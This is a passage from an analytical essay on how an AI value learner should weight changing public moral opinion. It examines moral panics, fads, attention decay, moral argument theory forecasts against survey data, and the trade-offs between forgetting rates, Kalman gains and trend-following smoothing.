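Moral panics fade quickly partly by definition. Volatility is one of the five criteria for a panic, so an alarm that lasts may not count as one. Cohen called panics "self-limiting, temporary and spasmodic" (quoted in Simply Psychology's *Moral Panic*).

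Suppose ten alarms begin, and five fade after one year while the other five last twenty. If researchers call only the first five panics, they will report that panics last a year on average. Someone who used that figure to predict how long a new alarm would last would guess far too low, because the average for all ten is 10.5 years. Requiring a panic to be out of proportion to the threat makes this bias worse. Concern about the abuse of children within families has persisted for decades and changed how schools and social services work, but Garland argues that much of this response was reasonable, so not all of it can be put down to panic. Lasting alarms are probably more likely to seem justified later, and therefore less likely to appear in the literature on panics.

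The literature also covers few alarms that never became panics. Critcher mentions internet pornography and rape as subjects that had many of the usual elements but led to no panic.

The closest measurement of this kind of bias comes from research on words. Denrell and Kovács (2015), in *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*, counted every word that first appeared in *The New York Times* between 1990 and 2006, a total of 662,868 including misspellings. They then tested whether a word that had become more common in one year would gain further in the next. Across all the words, one that had just risen appeared about 21% less often the next year than one that had stayed level, with earlier popularity and age held constant. When they repeated the analysis with only the 977 words that had been popular and then nearly vanished, the kind people remember as fads, a recent rise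 instead predicted about 12% more mentions, although that estimate was only marginally significant.

Studying only the famous cases had reversed the result, making rises seem self-reinforcing when in general they weren't. The test measured the momentum of new words, not the duration of moral alarms, but researchers who study only well-known panics select their cases in much the same way.

A list that recorded alarms as they began, and later the date each one ended, would avoid most of these problems. Critcher's review of 35 years of research covers case studies in seven main areas, from drugs to immigration, and mentions no such dataset. It also reports the criticism that the theory needs a better account of why panics end when they do. David and colleagues add that most researchers in the field prefer interpretation to measurement. The durations in the table are therefore examples, and their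 average would mean very little.

### Names that catch on quickly

Research on fads has better data, because governments record every child's name. Jonah Berger and Gaël Le Mens found in a century of these records that first names that became popular quickly also lost popularity quickly. They attribute the decline to parents avoiding names that look like fads. In *Why Things Become Unpopular* (2009), Berger says the result should extend to other choices that signal identity, including the decision to join a social movement.

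Other researchers accept the pattern but dispute the explanation. Bentley and Ormerod (2009), in *Traditional models already explain adoption/abandonment pattern*, argue that it follows from ordinary models of how things spread, in which a name declines as it runs out of new people to adopt it. Berger and Le Mens (2009), in *Reply to Bentley and Ormerod*, reject this and question a key assumption of those models. Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012), in *You Name It*, reproduce the matching speeds of rise and fall with a model in which names spread like an infection, with a delay and some memory of past popularity. If a model like this is right, the fast rise and the fast fall would both result from how easily the name spreads. The rise may then not cause the fall, and slowing a name's adoption would not necessarily make it last.

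Baby names differ from moral opinions in ways that make it unwise to apply the result directly. Parents choose a child's name once, so a name declines when later parents choose differently, without anyone changing their mind. Names also compete, since a child usually has only one first name. Parents may value novelty for its own sake, which few people do when judging whether murder is wrong. Support for same-sex marriage is a counterexample, since it rose unusually fast for a moral opinion and kept rising for 26 years.

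The drug panic doesn't show the symmetry either, as far as polls can measure it. Concern took 41 months to rise from 2% to 64% and 11 months to fall to 10%. Berger's extension is more plausible for public displays of opinion, such as joining a march or posting a slogan, because other people can learn something about a person from these but not from an anonymous answer to a pollster.

### How quickly attention decays

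Attention to a subject can fade within days. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) averaged 2,362 records of how often the news and Twitter mentioned public figures after their deaths. The researchers fitted the equation

S(t) = at⁻ᵇ + c,

where S(t) is the attention t days after the death, at⁻ᵇ is a temporary burst and c is a lasting level. The exponent b, which sets how quickly the burst fades, was 1.34 for the news and 1.54 for Twitter. The burst fell below the lasting level after 14 days in the news and 18 on Twitter.

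A burst of this shape has no fixed half-life. With b = 1.34, it halves within about 16 hours of the end of the first day, but from day 14 it takes more than nine days to halve, so no single forgetting factor would match both periods. The researchers interpret the lasting level as fame that people had built up during their lives, rather than an effect of their deaths.

People may also be losing interest in subjects faster than they used to. Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, found that a hashtag stayed among Twitter's 50 most popular for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Popularity rose and fell more steeply, but the peaks were no higher. Films, books and Google searches showed a similar acceleration, while scientific citations and visits to Wikipedia showed almost none. The researchers suggest that people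 tire of each subject sooner and move on to a new one because they produce and consume more material.

This would fit the sociologist Chris Jenks's suggestion, reported by David and colleagues, that moral panics have become shorter and follow each other more quickly. But the Twitter figures measure how often people used a hashtag, not what they thought. Someone can stop posting about a cause and still support it. The connection between attention and opinion also seems to vary. Support for Black Lives Matter fell as coverage of the 2020 protests declined, whereas attitudes to marijuana took decades to change. Faster news could therefore shorten some swings in moral opinion without shortening others.

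## Whether a lasting shift can be recognised early

If developers could tell early whether a change would last, a value learner would not have to treat every change alike. Past polls on the same question are a poor guide, because the first half of a temporary swing looks like a lasting trend. The most developed alternative is moral argument theory, which Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling proposed in 2015. It uses the kinds of reasons that support each side to predict where opinion will go.

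### Arguments that persuade everyone

When researchers ask people what matters in a moral judgment, liberals mostly name harm, violence, fairness and liberty. Conservatives name these too, but give similar weight to loyalty, authority and purity. According to the theory, an opinion therefore gains supporters if arguments based on the four concerns both groups share favour it over its opposite.

The case for same-sex marriage, for example, rests mainly on fairness and liberty, and the case against it on purity and authority. Arguments for it can persuade liberals who oppose it, but arguments against it usually don't persuade liberals who support it, so liberals drift towards support. Conservatives are open to both kinds of argument and tend to move towards whichever opinion they hear defended more often. As liberals change their minds, conservatives hear support defended more often, and they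 later move towards it too.

Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, tested the assumption about persuasion on 375 Americans. Participants rated nine moral positions from −100 to 100. A week later, some read a short argument for each position before rating it again, and a control group read none. Arguments based on harm and fairness raised agreement by about nine points relative to the control group, among both liberals and conservatives. Arguments based on loyalty, authority and purity raised it by eight points among conservatives but had no significant effect on liberals.

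These results fit the theory, but the effects are small on a 200-point scale, and the researchers measured them within minutes. They did not test whether the new opinions lasted. This is a serious gap, because the theory depends on at least some people keeping the opinions they reached through arguments, and the effects of laboratory exercises on implicit bias disappeared within days.

### From arguments to a forecast

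Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, explain how to measure an opinion's "argument advantage". Participants answer a moral question yes or no, then tick the arguments on a list that support their answer. They also tick the arguments they would expect someone on the other side to choose. Only harm, violence, fairness and liberty count towards the score:

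advantage of "yes" = (number ticked for "yes")/4 − (number ticked for "no")/4.

If someone ticks fairness and harm for "yes" and liberty for "no", the score is 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. The researchers average the scores of about 100 people per question. Scores can range from −1 to 1, but on 27 questions from American election surveys the averages ran only from −0.24 to 0.28.

Liberals and conservatives largely agree about which arguments support which side of an issue, even when they disagree about which side is right, and their scores had a correlation of 0.92. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* reports similar agreement between men and women, and between young and old. Researchers can therefore score an issue that no pollster has asked about, which methods based on past polls cannot do.

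To turn scores into forecasts, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, use the equations

logit(yₜ₊₁) = logit(yₜ) + c + error,

c = α + β × advantage,

where yₜ is the share of the public holding an opinion in year t, and logit(y) = ln(y/(1 − y)). The logit keeps forecasts between 0% and 100%. From GSS trends up to 2018, the researchers estimated that α = 0.00 and β = 0.24.

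If same-sex marriage has an advantage of 0.25, near the top of the measured range, then c = 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.06 a year. Support was 27% in 1996, and logit(0.27) is −0.99. Over 26 years, c adds 26 × 0.06 = 1.56, which brings the logit to 0.57, or 64%. Gallup found 71% in 2022. The same advantage has less effect as support nears 100%. In ten years it raises support by about 15 points from 50%, but by only about four points from 90%.

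### How well the forecasts did

The theory accounts well for past American trends. Jansson, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) found that it fitted 44 years of polling on moral questions, and *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* reports a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and the trend in support across 35 policies.

Forecasting is a harder test. Strimling and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. One assumed that opinion would stay where it was, and the other that each past trend would continue. A value learner with a very short memory would make the no-change forecast. The table gives each method's typical error in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the reported mean squared error.

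| Forecast | No change | Past trend | Argument advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, from data up to 2010 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| 2018, from data up to 2014 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 2018, from data up to 2016 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2021, from data up to 2018 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 2021, without 14 questions | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

The first three rows are reconstructions. Nobody could have made the first forecast in 2010, because the theory didn't exist yet and nobody had collected the scores. Only the 2021 forecasts were real predictions, which Strimling and colleagues registered for 102 questions before the results came out. The 2021 survey included 60 of those questions. By the measure they had chosen in advance, the argument method beat the no-change forecast by a small but significant margin and tied with the forecast based on past trends. Strimling makes a stronger claim in *The triumph of secular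 individualism*, published by the researchers' employer, the Institute for Futures Studies, where he says the model did "considerably better than all known methods".

The argument method looks better if we count only the direction of change. It was right for 68% of the 60 questions, compared with 60% for past trends, a difference of five questions. It also explained 13% of the variance in how much opinion changed, compared with 11% for past trends.

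The researchers then dropped 14 questions connected with the murder of George Floyd or the attack on the US Capitol. These questions concerned police violence, the treatment of Black Americans, and free speech for racists and for people who advocate military rule. On the remaining 46, the argument method predicted the direction correctly for 76% and explained 39% of the variance, compared with 61% and 15% for past trends. However, the researchers had not preregistered this exclusion and chose it after seeing where the errors were largest. Their percentages imply that the argument method predicted the direction correctly for only six of the 14 dropped questions.

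There is a good case for the exclusion, since the theory was never meant to predict riots or murders. The GSS's move to web interviews also distorted the 2021 answers, which may explain some of the errors. But a developer would have to decide in advance which questions an event would disturb, so I would put more weight on the 68% than on the 76%.

### Ninety-four societies

*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies, using data from two international survey programmes that began in the 1980s. The researchers asked 965 people in the United States and Greece to rate the arguments on each issue, and the scores were nearly identical in the two countries. In the preregistered analysis, the correlation between argument advantage and the rate of change was 0.87 for ten issues from one programme and 0.54 for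 15 issues from the other. Across all 33 issues it was 0.63, so the scores explained about 40% of the variation in rates of change.

Acceptance of homosexuality had the largest advantage and grew fastest. The odds that someone considered it justifiable (the share who did divided by the share who didn't) rose by a factor of 1.9 per decade. Opinion also moved faster towards the advantaged side in societies where people judge right and wrong more by harm and fairness than by loyalty, authority and purity.

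The clearest failure concerned immigrants' rights. Arguments from fairness and liberty strongly favour giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, yet support for this fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that migration had increased and that people were responding to its consequences. Acceptance of parents beating their children also rose slightly in the 35 countries with data, although the arguments were against it.

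The researchers collected the argument ratings after the opinions had changed, so this was not a forecast. People may find it easier to think of respectable arguments for a side that has been gaining support. Liberals and conservatives agreed on the scores, which makes this less worrying, but both groups have lived through the same changes.

The study also found that, on the 25 issues with enough data, change in the earlier part of the record correlated at 0.66 with change in the later part. Past direction therefore predicted later change about as well as the arguments did. The theory's practical advantage is greatest for new issues, which have no past direction to use.

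### The forecasts meet the 2022 and 2024 surveys

Strimling and colleagues published forecasts up to 2030. The institute summarised them in April 2022 by saying that "almost all moral issues are moving in the liberal direction". It expected spanking to become a marginal practice and support for abortion rights to grow slowly until it dominated. It also predicted that within 15 years most Americans would want parents to share parental leave equally.

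The table shows how answers to five of the GSS's moral questions have changed since 2018, the forecasts' starting point. The figures on same-sex relations up to 2022 are calculated from the counts in *homosex*, a documentation page for the survey, and exclude people who gave no opinion.

| More liberal answer in the GSS | 2018 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex relations are not wrong at all | 57% | 62% | 61% | 55% |
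| Sex before marriage is not wrong at all | 62% | 66% | 69% | 65% |
| Abortion should be legal for any reason | 50% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Oppose the death penalty for murder | 37% | 44% | 40% | 40% |
| Require a police permit to buy a gun | 72% | 67% | 71% | 70% |

Comparing 2024 with 2018 is safer than comparing it with 2021, when the survey missed many of the most religious Americans. Between 2018 and 2024, three of the five answers became more common and two became slightly less common. Support for legal abortion rose as predicted, but by ten points in six years, which is not slow. The *Dobbs* ruling of 2022 is an event outside the theory, but six of the ten points came by 2021. Five questions are too few to judge forecasts for 102, but these results don't suggest that nearly all attitudes are moving in one direction.

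The theory did worst on same-sex relations. In 2021, questions about homosexuality had been among its successes, with a typical error of 1.9 points compared with 3.9 for the no-change forecast. With an advantage of 0.25, the formula would have predicted a rise from 57% in 2018 to 65% in 2024, ten points above the actual figure. For Gallup's question on same-sex marriage, it would have predicted a rise from 71% in 2022 to 76% in 2026, but support fell to 65%.

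### Can the theory explain the decline on gay rights?

The mathematical model behind the theory cannot produce such a decline. In the version that Strimling and colleagues give in the 2025 paper, a share q of the public is liberal. At each step, everyone has a probability d of hearing an argument for someone else's opinion, and a probability s of being persuaded if the two disagree. The exception is that liberals who hold the advantaged opinion are less easily persuaded to leave it, by a proportion a that represents the size of the advantage. If we add up the model's equations for liberals and conservatives, the change in average support for the advantaged opinion at each step is

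d × s × a × q × l × (1 − m),

where l is support among liberals and m is support in the whole public. None of these quantities can be negative. A weaker advantage or a smaller share of liberals would slow the rise, but could only bring it to a stop.

The model also predicts that conservatives' support will grow whenever it is lower than liberals'. Republicans and conservatives are not quite the same people, but Republicans' support for same-sex marriage was already well below Democrats' in 2022 and has fallen sharply since.

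The explanation must therefore lie outside the model, and politics is one candidate. Gallup notes that the decline came as conservative leaders pushed back against diversity programmes. The Survey Center on American Life (2026) adds that organised religious resistance was weakening during the earlier rise. In the model, people hear each side in proportion to how many people hold its view. If one side campaigns harder or falls silent, this is no longer true, and opinion can move towards the side with the weaker arguments.

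A policy brief from the Institute for Futures Studies says that individual events can affect opinion in the short term, while the effect of argument advantage grows over time. That may be right, but the theory doesn't specify how long the short term is, so any decline could count as a temporary disturbance.

Another possibility is that the advantage itself has shrunk. Opponents of gay rights may now rely more on claims about harm or fairness, which could persuade liberals too. The model assumes the arguments stay fixed, and Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly. Repeating the argument survey would be cheap and would show whether the score has changed. If it is still about 0.25, the formula predicts support for same-sex marriage will return to 71% in about five years. If support were still falling in 2031, the theory would be hard to defend on the issue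 that once seemed to confirm it best.

### Speed as a warning

First names that catch on quickly also tend to disappear quickly, which suggests that fast changes in opinion might be less likely to last. In 2020, for example, views of the police worsened sharply within a week but had recovered by the following January, whereas the most durable rises in American polls averaged one or two points a year.

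But the speed of a change can be misleading. Gallup's figure for the moral acceptance of gay and lesbian relations dropped by seven points in 2023 and had not recovered three years later. After the drop, Downey's *Backlash of Homophobia?* gave several reasons to doubt that it was a long-term reversal, beginning with the variation in the series from year to year. This was reasonable, since a change that large in one year is usually at least partly chance.

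At ordinary speeds the sign is no use at all, because lasting trends and thermostatic swings move at about the same pace.

### Parallel movement across groups

A change that appears in every party and generation seems less likely to be a temporary political dispute. Support for same-sex marriage rose at about the same rate in every generation, and Downey (2023) found that disapproval of homosexuality had declined among strongly religious, less religious and unaffiliated Americans. After George Floyd's murder, by contrast, Democrats and Republicans ended up further apart and the national average returned to its earlier level.

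Attitudes have also moved in the same direction across groups before several reversals. Support for legal marijuana fell in every generation during the 1980s, then rose for three decades. The 2025 swing on immigration appeared in every party group, though it was at least partly thermostatic, meaning a reaction against the direction of policy. Acceptance of same-sex relations was rising in both parties before it fell among Republicans.

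A widening gap between groups also does not show that a change is temporary. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2024), in *A cultural evolution theory for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions*, discuss the idea that opinion follows an S-shaped curve among liberals and a similar but later one among conservatives. The groups would then move apart at first and come back together as conservatives caught up. Someone who waited for both groups to move in parallel before calling a change lasting would miss the early part of the changes that should last under this theory.

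Changes in survey method can also distort this sign. Between 2021 and 2024, acceptance of same-sex relations in the GSS fell in every age group and among Democrats, independents and Republicans. The return of religious respondents could have lowered the figure in all these groups at once, without a broad change in attitudes.

### Implicit attitudes as an early warning

The evidence that the timed tests give advance notice comes from one episode, the recent reversal, when implicit bias on four topics changed direction about a year before stated bias did. Around 2016, implicit bias rose on several topics but stated bias did not follow, so the same sign would have been a false alarm.

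### When the signs agree

A test that requires several signs to agree can also fail, and gay rights are again an example. By early 2020, support for same-sex marriage had been rising steadily for more than twenty years, in every generation. Implicit and stated bias against gay people were both falling, and the arguments favoured further acceptance. Within three years support had stopped rising. Charlesworth, who had spent years measuring the decline in bias, wrote with the psychologist Eli Finkel in January 2026 that "this reversal stunned us", according to the news site Zeale.

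Yet some predictions based on these signs were right. Support for same-sex marriage rose by 44 points between 1996 and 2022, and 38 of those points remain. Someone in 2020 could have correctly predicted that most of the change would last another six years, but would have been wrong to expect support to keep rising. A developer has to keep these predictions separate, because evidence that people will keep a new opinion is not evidence that others will go on adopting it.

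## What a given forgetting rate does with each kind of change

A developer who can't tell early whether a change in opinion will last may decide to treat all changes alike and give the learner one fixed forgetting rate. We can then calculate what the learner does with a trend, a burst and a cycle. Let h be its half-life in years, y the public's average opinion and m the learner's estimate of it. If judgments arrive continuously, the estimate moves towards current opinion at a speed of

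a × (y − m), where a = ln(2)/h.

The rate a is 0.69 per year for a half-life of one year, 0.14 for five years and 0.07 for ten. With yearly steps, the forgetting factors for these half-lives are 0.5, 0.87 and 0.93.

### Trends, bursts and cycles

When opinion rises by a steady s points a year, the estimate falls behind until a × gap = s. As with the simulated personal assistants, the lag is then the speed of the change divided by the learning rate:

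eventual lag = s/a.

For a trend of 1.7 points a year, the lag is 2.5 points with a half-life of one year, 12.3 with five years and 24.5 with ten. (With only one poll a year, a learner with a one-year half-life is 1.7 points behind just after each poll and 3.4 points behind just before the next.) A learner with a ten-year half-life that started from the correct figure for same-sex marriage in 1996 would have put support at about 51% in 2022, when Gallup found 71%. Its estimate would then have kept rising during the decline, to 55% in 2026, because even the falling polls were above its estimate.

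A learner with a long memory lags much less behind slow trends than behind fast ones. Where opinion moves by 0.4 points a year, as it did on communist books in libraries, the three lags are 0.6, 2.9 and 5.8 points.

*PEARL* (2026), which proposes a method for selectively forgetting outdated preferences, does not test preferences that drift at a constant rate, on the grounds that real preferences settle after a transition. That may be true when one person takes up a new hobby, but public support for same-sex marriage rose at a nearly constant rate for 26 years, and few developers could wait that long for a transition to finish.

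Now suppose opinion jumps by 15 points and the jump then fades with a half-life of six months. The estimate rises for as long as opinion is above it, and peaks when the two meet. If r is the half-life of the burst divided by the half-life of the learner, the peak is

peak response = 15 × r^(1/(1 − r)).

For a learner with a one-year half-life, r = 0.5 and the peak is 15 × 0.5² = 3.75 points, a year after the jump. With half-lives of five and ten years, the peaks are 1.2 and 0.6 points. For a given jump, the size of the peak depends only on the ratio of the half-lives, so a burst that faded in six weeks, like the extra support for Black Lives Matter in 2020, would move the one-year learner by about 1.2 points.

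Whether this small response is a success depends on whether the developer wants to estimate current opinion or the level to which opinion will return. All three learners are wrong about current opinion by 15 points on the day of the jump, but the ten-year learner is never more than 0.6 points from the level to which opinion will return.

The third input is a smooth cycle that repeats every P years, like a much simplified version of opinion that moves against the party in power. The estimate follows the same cycle with smaller swings, and the share of each swing that gets through is

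share = a/√(a² + ω²), where ω = 2π/P.

For a sixteen-year cycle, ω is 0.39 and the shares are 87%, 33% and 17%. The estimates peak 1.3, 3.1 and 3.6 years after opinion does, so the ten-year learner's estimate is still rising during most of the first presidential term in which opinion falls.

| Learner's half-life | Lag on a trend of 1.7 points a year | Peak response to a 15-point burst | Share of a 16-year cycle | Share of an 8-year cycle |
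|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 points | 3.8 points | 87% | 66% |
| 5 years | 12.3 points | 1.2 points | 33% | 17% |
| 10 years | 24.5 points | 0.6 points | 17% | 9% |

These inputs are illustrations. The trend is among the fastest that American polls have recorded for a lasting change, the burst fades more slowly than support for Black Lives Matter did, and no real political cycle is so regular. But the trade-off doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Keeping the lag on the trend below four points requires a half-life of no more than 1.6 years, and the learner then passes on 73% of the sixteen-year cycle. Passing on no more than a quarter of that cycle requires a half-life of at least 6.8 years, and the lag then grows to about 17 points.

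Instead of using exponential forgetting, a developer could give the last sixteen years equal weight and ignore everything earlier. This average would remove a sixteen-year cycle completely, because its highs and lows would cancel. Nau (2014) explains in *Forecasting with moving averages* that such an average lags by the average age of its data, which here is 8.5 years, or about 14 points on the trend. Exponential forgetting with the same lag would still let through 29% of the cycle. However, the sixteen-year average works only if the cycle stays at sixteen years. If the cycle took twelve years, the average would let through about a fifth of it.

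*Controllable AI* (2026) cites a theoretical result that exponential down-weighting of old preference data has "bounded regret", meaning the outcome can be worse than the best possible one only by a limited amount. That limit can still be high. For example, the ten-year learner's lag on the trend is also bounded, but at 24.5 points.

### Sampling noise alone favours a short memory

The usual argument for a long memory is that single polls are unreliable. To find out how much memory this justifies, we need a model in which opinion really changes and polls measure it imperfectly. The standard choice is a random walk observed with noise:

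yₜ = μₜ + εₜ,

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + ηₜ.

Here yₜ is the poll result in year t, μₜ is true opinion, εₜ is the poll's error and ηₜ is the year's real change, which is equally likely to go either way and never wears off. The best forgetting rate depends only on q, the variance of the real changes divided by the variance of the errors. (The variance is the average squared size.)

The derivation is short if we measure all variances in units of the noise variance, so that a poll has variance 1.

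1. Let p be the variance of the learner's error just before a new poll. The most accurate combination of the old estimate and the poll gives the poll a weight of K = p/(p + 1).
2. Combining the two reduces the variance of the learner's error to p/(p + 1), which is also K.
3. Over the next year opinion moves, which adds q. The variance before the next poll is therefore K + q.
4. After many polls the variance settles, so p = K + q. Substituting this into the first step gives K² + qK − q = 0.

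The positive solution is

K = (−q + √(q² + 4q))/2,

and the forgetting factor is γ = 1 − K. Alyami and Das, in *The Role of Kalman Gain and Noise Covariance Selection*, derive the first three steps in full. K is known as the Kalman gain, after the method of tracking that uses it. Shephard (2013), in *Martingale unobserved component models*, gives the settled value in an equivalent form and points out that the model supplies a justification for exponential forgetting, since the best estimate is then exactly an exponentially weighted average.

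For a poll of 1,000 people on an evenly divided question, the noise variance is 2.5 (a standard error of 1.6 points, squared). Suppose that opinion typically moves by 1.5 points a year, a variance of 2.25. Then q = 0.9 and

K = (−0.9 + √(0.81 + 3.6))/2 = (−0.9 + 2.1)/2 = 0.6.

So γ is 0.4, and the half-life is about nine months. The learner should give more weight to the latest poll than to all the earlier ones together. Its typical error is then 1.2 points. The error is 1.3 points with a half-life of one year, 2.7 with five years and 3.9 with ten. A learner that used only the latest poll would have a typical error of 1.6 points, so on these assumptions it would do better than one with a half-life of five or ten years.

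The best half-life is longer when opinion moves more slowly, but opinion must move very little to justify a long one. If opinion typically moves by 0.4 points a year, the best half-life is 2.7 years. Sampling noise would justify a half-life of ten years only if opinion moved by about 0.11 points in a typical year. At that rate, opinion would typically end up only half a point from where it started after 25 years, because random movements partly cancel. Larger samples also shorten the best half-life. With 10,000 people per poll and opinion moving by 0.4 points a year, it falls to three and a half months.

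We can also run the formula backwards to find what a developer implicitly assumes by choosing a forgetting factor:

q = (1 − γ)²/γ.

Some of Son and colleagues' tests use γ = 0.95, which gives q = 0.0026. This γ is best if the typical real change in one step is about a twentieth of the typical error in that step's data. That may be a sensible assumption when a step is a day and a handful of people give feedback. For yearly polls of 1,000 people, it would mean that opinion moved by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

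An approximate forgetting rate is usually good enough, because small changes near the best setting hardly affect the average error. Nau calls this the "flat minimum". In his example, weights on new data between 0.2 and 0.5 work about equally well, though the higher weights give more false alarms about changes in direction. Son and colleagues likewise found in a synthetic test that final accuracy was stable for γ from 0.5 to 0.9. But preferences in that test stopped changing 34 steps before the end. By the end, even with γ = 0.9, which forgets most slowly in that range, evidence from before the preferences settled had less than 3% of its original weight. The test also had no temporary swing that might have misled the settings that forget faster.

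The random walk is the weakest assumption, because it makes every real change permanent. *Understanding persuasion and activation in presidential campaigns* (Kaplan, Park and Gelman, 2011) contrasts it with mean reversion, in which events move opinion but voters end up at positions they were always likely to take. *A Non-random Walk Down Campaign Street*, a blog post about the paper, reports that polls from the 2000, 2004 and 2008 elections fit mean reversion and not a random walk. As election day approached, people's votes became easier to predict from their ideology and party. Votes differ from moral judgments, but views of the police in 2020 also returned most of the way to their earlier levels. A developer who wants a long memory has to justify it by real changes that don't last, because sampling noise isn't enough.

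### A permanent part and a temporary part

Shephard describes a simple extension of the model that allows for such changes. Adding ordinary sampling noise to it gives

yₜ = μₜ + cₜ + εₜ,

cₜ₊₁ = ρcₜ + κₜ.

The permanent part μₜ is a random walk as before. The temporary part cₜ keeps a fraction ρ (rho) of its size each year, while new events κₜ add to it. A swing has a half-life of six months if ρ is 0.25 and four years if ρ is 0.84.

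Suppose the developer wants the learner to follow only the permanent part. Let Q be the variance of its yearly changes, R the noise variance, S the variance of the temporary part, and b = ln(2) divided by the half-life of the swings. Treating yearly polls as a continuous stream, the average squared error of a learner with rate a is

Q/(2a) + Ra/2 + Sa/(a + b).

The first term is the error from lagging behind lasting change, and it falls when the learner forgets faster. The second is sampling noise, and the third is the error from treating temporary changes in opinion as permanent. Both rise when the learner forgets faster. The table gives the half-life with the smallest total error, assuming polls of 1,000 people and temporary swings that are typically five points.

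| Typical yearly change in the permanent part | No temporary swings | Swings with a half-life of six months | Swings with a half-life of four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 9 months | 2.4 years | 4 years |
| 0.4 points | 2.7 years | 10 years | 26 years |

A ten-year memory is therefore defensible for an opinion that changes slowly and has frequent short swings. Larger samples would make little difference, because a mood that people share doesn't average out. But when lasting change is fast and swings are slow (the top right of the table), even the best half-life leaves a typical error of 4.4 points, not much better than the five points from simply reporting the latest state of opinion.

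A learner that fitted the whole model could do better by estimating μₜ and cₜ separately instead of keeping one average. It would divide each surprise between the permanent and temporary parts, then revise the division as more polls came in. But both kinds of change look the same at first.

If a sudden 15-point shift is lasting, a poll taken straight afterwards and a later one should agree apart from sampling error. If the shift fades with a half-life of six months, the second poll should be lower by 1.6 points after one month and 4.4 points after three. Only the three-month drop reaches the 4.4-point threshold for a real difference, so the developer has to wait at least that long. A five-point shift with the same half-life takes a year and a half to reach the threshold. With a half-life of four years, the waits are two years for the larger shift and twelve years for the smaller one. More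 frequent polls would shorten these waits, but they can't detect fading before it happens.

The same difficulty arises when there is no single event and the developer has to estimate the model from a series of polls. The variance of the difference between two polls n years apart is

nQ + 2S(1 − ρⁿ) + 2R.

The variance from permanent change grows in proportion to the gap of n years, while the variance from temporary change grows at first and then levels off. Suppose all the real movement is temporary, with typical swings of five points and a half-life of four years. It contributes 8.0 to the variance at a gap of one year and 14.6 at two years. A random walk that also contributed 8.0 at one year would contribute almost the same at two, 15.9. The two become easy to tell apart only at long gaps, such as sixteen years, when the temporary change contributes 47 and the random walk 127. A researcher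 with a few years of data could therefore mistake temporary movement for a permanent drift of almost three points a year.

Psychologists have studied a related problem in people. According to *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, a learner should learn faster when there is real change and slower when there is noise, so it has to estimate both. This is hard because both make results more surprising. *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance* explains that the order of the results helps to tell them apart, because real change makes successive results more alike and noise makes them less alike. This helps to separate lasting change from sampling error, but it is much less useful for separating lasting change from a political mood that continues for several years, since successive polls also resemble each other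 during the mood.

In simulations for *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, a learner that could not represent noise treated it as real change and learned faster as noise increased. A value learner that could not represent temporary opinion would probably make a similar mistake and forget older evidence just when that evidence was needed.

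Letting the forgetting rate adjust itself doesn't remove the problem either. Shephard allows q to vary over time by running a thousand or more filters in parallel, each with its own q, and keeping those that predict the data best. An older rule, which he attributes to Trigg and Leach, sets the weight on new data to

|running average of the errors| / running average of |errors|.

When errors point in both directions, they cancel in the numerator and the weight stays small. When they all point the same way, the weight approaches 1 and the learner forgets almost everything old. This is right for a lasting trend. But on immigration, a learner using this rule would have given new data steadily more weight until 2024. Its estimate would then have been close to the peak of 55% wanting less immigration, just before opinion swung back.

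### Adding a slope

Lag on a steady trend has a well-known remedy, which is to estimate the trend as well as the level. Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, traces the method to wartime work for the US Navy. In 1944 Robert Brown developed a form of exponential smoothing to track submarines, so that destroyers could aim depth charges ahead of them. Charles Holt independently devised the version below in the 1950s:

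Lₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)(Lₜ₋₁ + Tₜ₋₁),

Tₜ = β(Lₜ − Lₜ₋₁) + (1 − β)Tₜ₋₁.

Lₜ is the estimated level and Tₜ the estimated slope, or change per year. The number α is the weight on new data, like K above, and β determines how fast the slope adapts. The forecast for k years ahead is Lₜ + kTₜ.

Once the slope is correct, the lag disappears. If opinion rises by s points a year and the learner's estimate has settled into rising at the same rate, then Tₜ = s and Lₜ₋₁ + s = Lₜ. The first equation becomes Lₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)Lₜ, which is true only if Lₜ = yₜ.

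The slope becomes a disadvantage when the trend turns. The table applies two learners to Gallup's figures on same-sex marriage. Both have α = 0.5, and the second also has a slope with β = 0.1, the highest value that Nau usually recommends. For simplicity, both are assumed to have settled into following a rise of 1.7 points a year by 2022.

| Year | Gallup | Estimate without a slope | Estimate with a slope | Estimated slope per year |
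|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 71% | 69.3% | 71.0% | +1.7 |
| 2023 | 71% | 70.2% | 71.9% | +1.6 |
| 2024 | 69% | 69.6% | 71.2% | +1.4 |
| 2025 | 68% | 68.8% | 70.3% | +1.2 |
| 2026 | 65% | 66.9% | 68.2% | +0.8 |

In 2022 the learner with a slope was exactly right, and the learner without one was 1.7 points too low. By 2026 the learner with a slope was 3.2 points too high, while the other was 1.9 points too high, and it still predicted that support would rise. Longer forecasts would have been less accurate. In 2022 the learner with a slope would have predicted 78% for 2026, 13 points above the poll. The forecasts of implicit bias about sexuality after 2020 also extended an earlier trend and failed in the same way.

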